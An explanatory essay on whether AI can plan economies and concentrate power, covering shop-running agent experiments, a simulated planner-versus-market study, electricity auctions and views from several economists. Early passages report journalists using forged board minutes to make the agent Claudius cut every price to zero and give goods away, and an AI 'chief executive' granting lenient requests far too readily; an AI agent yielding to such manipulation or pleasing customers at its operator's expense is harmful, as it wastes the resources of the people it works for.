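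For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Adding an AI "chief executive" helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

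The agents did worse with customers who were trying to exploit them. When Anthropic let nearly 70 Wall Street Journal journalists test the shop, they twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The second time, they used forged board minutes. Claudius gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and ended more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from training them to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. It also said they still needed a great deal of human support.

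Anthropic has since released far stronger models, so these failures are a poor guide to what AI can do now. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he did not think humans could run the office vending machine much better than AI. He is not a neutral judge, because his company sells such systems.

Andon Labs' larger experiment has gone less well. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop the company opened in April 2026, where an AI agent named Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report from five months later, which said that Luna's original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that its sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter found board games and soap dispensers in the shop, but no other customers.

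New shops often lose money, so one bad start is weak evidence about AI entrepreneurs. The office shop was an easier test because its customers could ask for what they wanted, while Luna had to guess what strangers would buy. Andon Labs learned from Luna's losses that this selection does not sell in that neighbourhood, but it could learn this only because customers were free to stay away and suppliers charged market prices.

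AI agents can also bargain with one another. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which agents bought and sold for its employees. The agents of 69 employees made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Sellers with the stronger of two models earned an average of $2.68 more per item, and employees with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The experiment suggests that prices can emerge without people haggling. But if a planner let AI agents compete, some differences in their results might reflect bargaining skill rather than better ideas about what to produce.

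### A simulated contest between planning and markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in the same simulated economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner received slightly inaccurate figures for demand and calculated how much every sector had to produce, including the inputs that sectors supply to one another. In the ordinary market, firms produced more when they expected higher margins, and prices rose or fell with excess demand over ten rounds. The "meta-market" also had smoother prices and extra reserves of supply. A scoring program combined eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet demand, inequality and corruption, into a single loss, so a lower number is better.

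| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in the ten main economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| Essential demand left unmet in a fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy, whatever weights the scoring program gave to different failures. But the rules heavily favoured the planner, as Fernández Salguero acknowledges. In a typical economy, 40.7% of sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter them however high the price rose. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

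Another bias arose because the scoring program counted goods used up in production as supply for households. Suppose an economy produces only grain and needs a fifth of each harvest for seed. If households want 100 tonnes, farms must grow 125. A planner who underestimates demand at 90 tonnes will order 112.5, and households will get only 90. The scoring program would compare the whole 112.5 tonnes with the 100 that households wanted and record no shortage. It made the same mistake with the planner's output in the simulation, where sectors also use up part of what other sectors produce.

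The experiment left nothing to discover, which is its most important limitation for this debate. The program gave the planner every sector's production methods and capacities, and nobody in the simulation could invent a product. Fernández Salguero writes that the experiment is "not yet a common discovery problem". The planner's victory therefore shows little more than that a planner can use the facts when it has nearly all of them, which Hayek had already conceded in 1945.

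Hayek expected such tests to be "of little interest", because competition cannot reveal anything new to an observer who already knows all the facts. He thought the only way to judge the merits of competition was to compare societies that relied on it with those that did not. This view makes his theory hard to refute and is probably too strict. An experimenter could know the facts, hide them from both the planner and the firms, and measure how quickly each found them. Fernández Salguero proposes a similar test in which planners and firms would search a changing set of technologies, make irreversible investments, and learn from their failures.

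### What an electricity market computes

Electricity markets are a real case of central calculation, with a grid operator's algorithm working from offers and bids. Pirrong compares these markets to market socialism.

Suppose that for the next hour one seller offers 100 megawatts (MW) at $20 per MW and another offers 100 MW at $50 per MW. Buyers need 150 MW. The algorithm chooses the cheapest supply, which is all 100 MW from the first seller and 50 MW from the second. At the prices offered, this costs 100 × $20 + 50 × $50 = $4,500.

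The market price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt. The first station is already at full capacity, so the extra megawatt would have to come from the second, at $50. This is a shadow price, like the one in the pump example. In this market both sellers receive the $50 price for everything they generate, so buyers pay 150 × $50 = $7,500. The first seller receives $5,000 for power it offered for $2,000, and the second receives the $2,500 it asked for.

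A real grid has far more stations, and the algorithm must also account for where the power is needed. No person could do the calculation every few minutes, so Lange was right that computers can take over this part of the market's work. But the algorithm relied on the sellers for the costs of $20 and $50 and the 100 MW capacity of each station. If the second seller finds cheaper fuel and can offer its power at $40, the algorithm cannot lower the price to $40 until it receives the new offer.

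A public owner could supply some of the same information. Engineers can measure how much fuel a station burns per megawatt, and an AI system could probably predict many breakdowns from sensor data. But the owner would still need a price for the fuel, from either a market or a wider plan. Private sellers do not always report their costs honestly. Buyers in the example cannot get 150 MW without the second station, so its owner could offer power at $80 and raise the price for everyone. Competition from other stations would limit this, and a regulator could too.

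The auction also takes the existing power stations as given. Suppose an investor sees the $50 price and believes she can build a 100 MW station that runs at $30. If she is right, the algorithm will buy 50 MW from her instead of from the $50 station, and the price will fall to $30. At that price she would earn nothing towards the cost of building the station, so she also has to judge how often demand will be high enough to return the price to $50. Forecasting software can help her judge this, but she will not know her actual running costs until the station is operating.

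## Would AI concentrate economic and political power?

An economic plan can waste resources and still give the people who make it control over everyone else. Suppose a market economy produces goods worth 100 and its ruler can collect 10 of that in taxes. If the ruler takes over the economy and runs it badly, output might fall to 60, but the ruler might be able to keep 25. Hayek's knowledge problem explains why output would fall, but even if his argument is sound, someone could still use AI to take control of an economy and profit from it.

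Control also takes less knowledge than good planning. A state that wants to seize grain only has to know roughly where it is and have the means to collect it, while a planner who wants to allocate grain well has to know what each farm could grow and what else people could do with the land and labour.

In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that AI could do all the computing and data collection that markets do, but argued that the concentration of power would be a major concern even if it could. His example was the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

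A state can do the same with bad information. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), written by political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a Chinese case. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Unlike Stalin, the Chinese planners did not know what they were taking, but both governments had the power to take it.

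Inefficiency limits control in the long run, because a ruler whose economy shrinks may lose a war or run out of money to pay soldiers. But this can take a long time, as it did in the Soviet Union, which lasted almost seventy years.

Acemoglu also saw a problem for Hayek within capitalism. Hayek assumed that markets keep the use of information decentralised, but Google and Microsoft, which led the development of AI when Acemoglu was writing, centralise it. He could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from one model. He expected control of data to keep new competitors out, and he blamed advertising that depends on constant engagement for spreading outrage and extremism. Acemoglu concluded that protecting decentralisation may now require regulation, although people have long cited Hayek to argue against regulation.

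### From market share to political influence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model predicts that AI will favour central ownership, describe three ways in which economic power could become political power.

One way economic concentration could increase political power is through lobbying. Suppose a new rule would cost 100 million customers $1 each and bring an industry $100 million. No customer would gain by spending a day fighting it. If fifty equal firms share the industry, each stands to gain $2 million and would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying. A single dominant firm would gain $100 million and could easily pay for the lobbying alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that US policy followed the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens.

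AI could also concentrate power through control of information. A company whose AI answers people's questions and summarises the news can influence which issues they think about and which arguments they hear, including arguments about how to regulate that company.

The slowest way AI could concentrate power is through education. If AI reduces the reward for skill, people have less reason to pursue education, and more educated populations tend to participate more in politics and have more stable democracies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call AI's effect on civic life an open question, and write that the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

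Their evidence that economic power is already becoming more concentrated comes mostly from the United States:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest retailers' share of the retail market | under 15% (1970s) | over 40% (2025) |
| Share of retail sales and jobs in businesses with a single shop | about half (1977) | about a third (2007) |
| Share of retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees | over half (1982) | about a quarter (2017) |
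| Ten largest firms' share of stock-market value | about 19% (2010) | about 38% (2025) |

Across the private sector, the four largest firms in an industry have gained 5 to 8 percentage points of market share since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, much more in sales than in staff. This makes it plausible that AI will have a similar effect, though successful firms may have more money to spend on technology.

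These figures provide little evidence about AI itself. The two measures that end in 2007 and 2017 can't reflect language models, and most of the growth in the largest retailers' share also came before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. The stock-market figure is more recent, but it measures what investors expect firms to earn, not what those firms control now.

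National concentration can also rise while shoppers get more choice. If 100 towns each have two independent grocers, all of equal size, the four largest grocers in the country together have 2% of the market. If four chains then each open a shop in every town and the independents close, the share of the four largest rises to 100%, but each shopper can choose between four shops instead of two. The national figure matters more for lobbying, though, because four chains can organise more easily than 200 independent grocers.

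Four large retailers each still plan inside a market, so together they are not a planned economy. The figures support the claim that technology helps some firms grow very large, but they don't show whether one authority could replace them all.

### Could AI spread power instead?

In his reply to the chapter, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well decentralise decisions. He points out that headquarters staff hold much tacit knowledge. At a franchise company, they understand marketing and supply chains, while the company's manual already spells out many of the local decisions. If AI lets a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock as well as they can, she may no longer need the franchise.

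Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move in this direction, but they expect central control to prevail where decisions in different places depend heavily on one another. A large chain would also keep some advantages that AI cannot copy, such as a famous brand and the power to demand discounts from suppliers.

AI might also let individuals do work that once required a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He adds that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers sophisticated tools for payments and logistics while leaving business decisions to the sellers. However, sellers who depend on a platform are subject to its fees and rules, so the platform's owner can gain power even as the number of independent businesses grows.

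Sam Altman's prediction that one person with AI could build a billion-dollar company is ambiguous in the same way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat it as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb treats it as possible evidence of decentralisation. Both could be right, because such a company would take business from large incumbents, but its owner would have no employees to share the money or decisions with.

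Page (2026) makes a similar argument about politics in *AI and democracy*. Citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a bad scenario, closer to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches its citizens.

The argument that AI will spread power depends on wide access. Goldfarb notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He thinks developers will find it hard to centralise power if several competing models remain and regulators permit open ones.

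So far there is plenty of competition, and Acemoglu's duopoly of Google and Microsoft has not lasted. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and modify the numbers that determine its behaviour. The company's announcement, *Inkling* (2026), includes a ranking based on people's blind comparisons of web apps built by different models. Anthropic's best model scored 1333 and Inkling 1257, three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven developers had a model within 84 points of the top.

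But Inkling's makers acknowledged that it was not the strongest model available, and it is expensive to run. It has 975 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they fill almost 490 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

Access to some of the most capable models was less secure. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could hack software. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Within days the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare (2026) describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

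These delays were short, which supports Goldfarb's expectation of rapid diffusion. They also show that even when millions of people use a model, a company or a government can decide whether they may continue. Nobody can withdraw an open model from people who have already downloaded it. But this also makes open models risky, and Goldfarb himself warns that wider access could make cyberattacks and advanced weapons easier to develop.

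Competition may not last either. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

### Will rulers still need officials?

The economist Roger Myerson expects AI to concentrate power by changing who does the work of large organisations. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he starts from a division between workers that became visible during the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they received information over the internet, applied their knowledge to it and sent out new information. "Caretakers" had to look after things in person. An AI can learn from a networker's messages and replies, so in principle it could replace anyone who works this way.

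Earlier, motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and telephone made human brains more useful by bringing them information from far away. Large organisations in the 20th century therefore needed many more educated people to process information, and Myerson thinks the growth of this literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse the trend by making administration cheaper, so that organisations could grow larger with fewer people directing them. He warns that this could concentrate power globally and undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, since employers may prefer investing in machines to training workers, who can use new skills to demand higher wages.

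The link between office work and democracy is uncertain, and Myerson himself hedges it with "may". The Soviet Union educated millions of people and employed them in offices without becoming a democracy. Cheaper administration also helps small organisations as well as large ones, as Goldfarb would point out. Myerson's argument is more convincing about influence inside organisations. Officials who carry out orders can also delay, leak or refuse them, and a ruler who needs fewer officials has fewer people to persuade.

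Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can replace officials so completely. They criticise the popular picture in which a leader's orders lose accuracy as they pass down through the ranks, and replacing the ranks with obedient AI agents solves the problem. In their view, much of officials' work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, for instance, the US War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones. An AI might calculate how many tractors the country must give up to build a thousand more army trucks, but it cannot calculate how many tractors a truck is worth until someone decides how much each goal matters.

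This objection is weaker against autocracy than against democratic planning, because a dictator could simply decide. Farrell and Shalizi reply that such choices come up at every level of an organisation, and that leaders' own aims are often confused and changeable. An AI could perhaps learn a ruler's preferences well enough to apply them to new cases, but it would have to guess on matters the ruler had never considered.

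Their other objections concern information. AI models work by summarising, and a summary always leaves something out. Models tend to be weakest in unusual cases, where an official may realise that a rule needs rethinking but an algorithm may apply it with misplaced confidence. Subordinates will also try to influence the model's output. When China's leaders judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, some officials manipulated the figures. If leaders relied on AI summaries instead, officials could write their documents to get favourable summaries.

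Repression also makes it harder for autocrats to predict unrest with AI, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions and the model has little open dissent to learn from. Farrell and Shalizi agree that AI makes it easier to monitor citizens at scale and to combine records scattered across a government. But they make a "hesitant bet" that AI will give leaders less control over bureaucracies than critics fear or enthusiasts hope.

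This is a good argument that a ruler can't have perfect control, but a ruler may not need it. Mao's government took the harvest despite knowing far too little about it. A state that could do without half its officials might make just as many mistakes but face much less obstruction. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could automate some bureaucratic processes entirely, so they disagree with Myerson partly about how many, which neither essay measures. Myerson calls all current predictions of AI's social effects informed speculation.

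### Many AIs instead of one

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* uses Hayek to argue that because knowledge is distributed, AI must be too, with each organisation training its own models and continuing to adapt them. A chef inventing a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display relies on knowledge that is local and constantly changing, but most AI today comes from a few companies that train a model and then stop changing it.

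It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where AI can advance without human participation. In both, people can state a fixed goal exactly, and no knowledge is hidden because everyone can see the board or the axioms. These two conditions are a useful test for economic tasks. Choosing which power stations to run has a clear goal but depends on costs that the owners know best. Designing a new product usually meets neither condition.

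The shopkeeper is a weaker example. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but they argue that Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from sales data. A chain could even try the same new display in hundreds of shops and compare the results, which no single shopkeeper can do. Whether local knowledge stays local therefore depends on the business and on who collects its data.

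Thinking Machines argues that if everyone uses models with the same values, whoever controls those values has enormous influence, and it warns that such a position "becomes a locus of power to be captured". This argument does not depend on Hayek, since it would hold even if one central model did every job better than local ones. The company also argues that rulers and companies who no longer need people's work lose a reason to care about those people's interests, which is close to Myerson's fear.

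Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells Tinker, a service that customers use to train models for their own purposes, and it released Inkling as a starting point for them. The company acknowledges in the essay that it benefits when its customers make use of what sets them apart. Farrell and Shalizi, who sell no such product, agree with part of the argument. They expect a less centralised economy if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones.

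Local models would protect better against powerful companies than against governments. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

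Torges says his figures mix gut estimates with a simple model that itself uses gut estimates, so they deserve little weight. His reason for worrying more about governments is stronger. A government can order a company, even one that owns its AI, to hand over or withdraw a model, and it has police and an army to enforce the order.
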